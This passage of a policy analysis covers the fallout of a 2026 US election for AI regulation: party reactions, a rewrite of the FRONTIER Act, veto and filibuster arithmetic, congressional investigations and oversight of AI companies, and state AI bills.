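Democrats mostly took the election as a mandate to act on AI. Miller and colleagues reported that Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, called the results an "early tremor of a much bigger AI ...". Senator Ed Markey said Congress would issue so many subpoenas that it would need to plant new forests. Steinhauser told Giella that people had called it the "AI election" for a reason.

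Hashim, whose newsletter follows AI safety closely, disagreed, writing that AI had not decided how people voted except in certain local races and ballot measures, but that the votes would determine what happened to AI. Survey evidence fits his first claim better than it fits Steinhauser's label.

Some Republicans blamed their party's friendship with technology companies. McHugh, Sutton and colleagues report in *Big Tech goes down with GOP* that Evan Swarztrauber, a Republican consultant, called the war with Iran and its effects at home the top factors, but said the party's association with "runaway AI" was "certainly not helping". Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, went further, saying Americans had rejected "the alliance of Big AI and Big Government". Both had reasons to say so. Cochrane belongs to the wing of the party already skeptical of the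 alliance, and Swarztrauber had worked for a regulator.

Companies seem to have concluded they had an image problem. OpenAI planned a publicity campaign that would rename data centers "AI compute campuses", according to IBTimes' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress*. Ron Conway, who had stopped giving to Leading the Future, started a separate effort to repair Silicon Valley's relations with Democrats.

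### The first month in Congress

Six days after the election, the outgoing Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change federal building permits and direct energy regulators to protect customers from the costs of data centers. That is a large majority for the campaign's most prominent AI issue, though some senators may have cared mainly about the permits. The vote opened the bill to amendments but did not pass it.

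Bills on the most powerful models moved more slowly. The leading one in the House, the FRONTIER Act, began in July as a joint proposal by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would have stopped states from adding their own rules on audits, risk transparency and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan outlined a version that would override a state law only if it were weaker than the federal one, and would require disclosures and audits when companies use AI systems to help build new ones. Lau and colleagues reported that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

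Her rewrite is a small test of whether the election helped. It gives safety advocates more of what they want, but the bill may lose its Republican sponsor as a result. Democrats will have 56 senators, but most bills need 60 votes to end debate and overcome a filibuster. Before the election, Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 Republicans in the House.

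Hashim expects a strong law anyway, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models, in the first few months of 2027. He thinks Republicans will feel freer to defy Trump and that Trump might even sign it. National Law Review considers gridlock a real possibility until the 2028 election, and expects children's online safety and chip export controls to have the best chance of passing. Its forecast looks safer because it does not depend on Trump changing his mind.

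Democrats can do more through investigations, which don't need the president's signature. House committee leaders have already asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. Chip exports drew even more attention, but that push came largely from a scandal over Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese spy and had little to do with campaign promises. AP reported that senators questioned Huang in early December.

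Members of both parties have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House. It has more than two dozen members and plans to help write bills and to advise Congress quickly when AI systems malfunction. But a caucus can't pass laws or issue subpoenas, and Democrats haven't agreed on a committee to focus on AI. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, left open the possibility of a special panel. In November, some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdiction.

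States may move first. Democrats gained six governorships in November and now hold 30. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who withdrew his AI transparency bill earlier in 2026, plans to reintroduce it next session. He told a panel described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He opposed a proposed three-year federal ban on some state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI".
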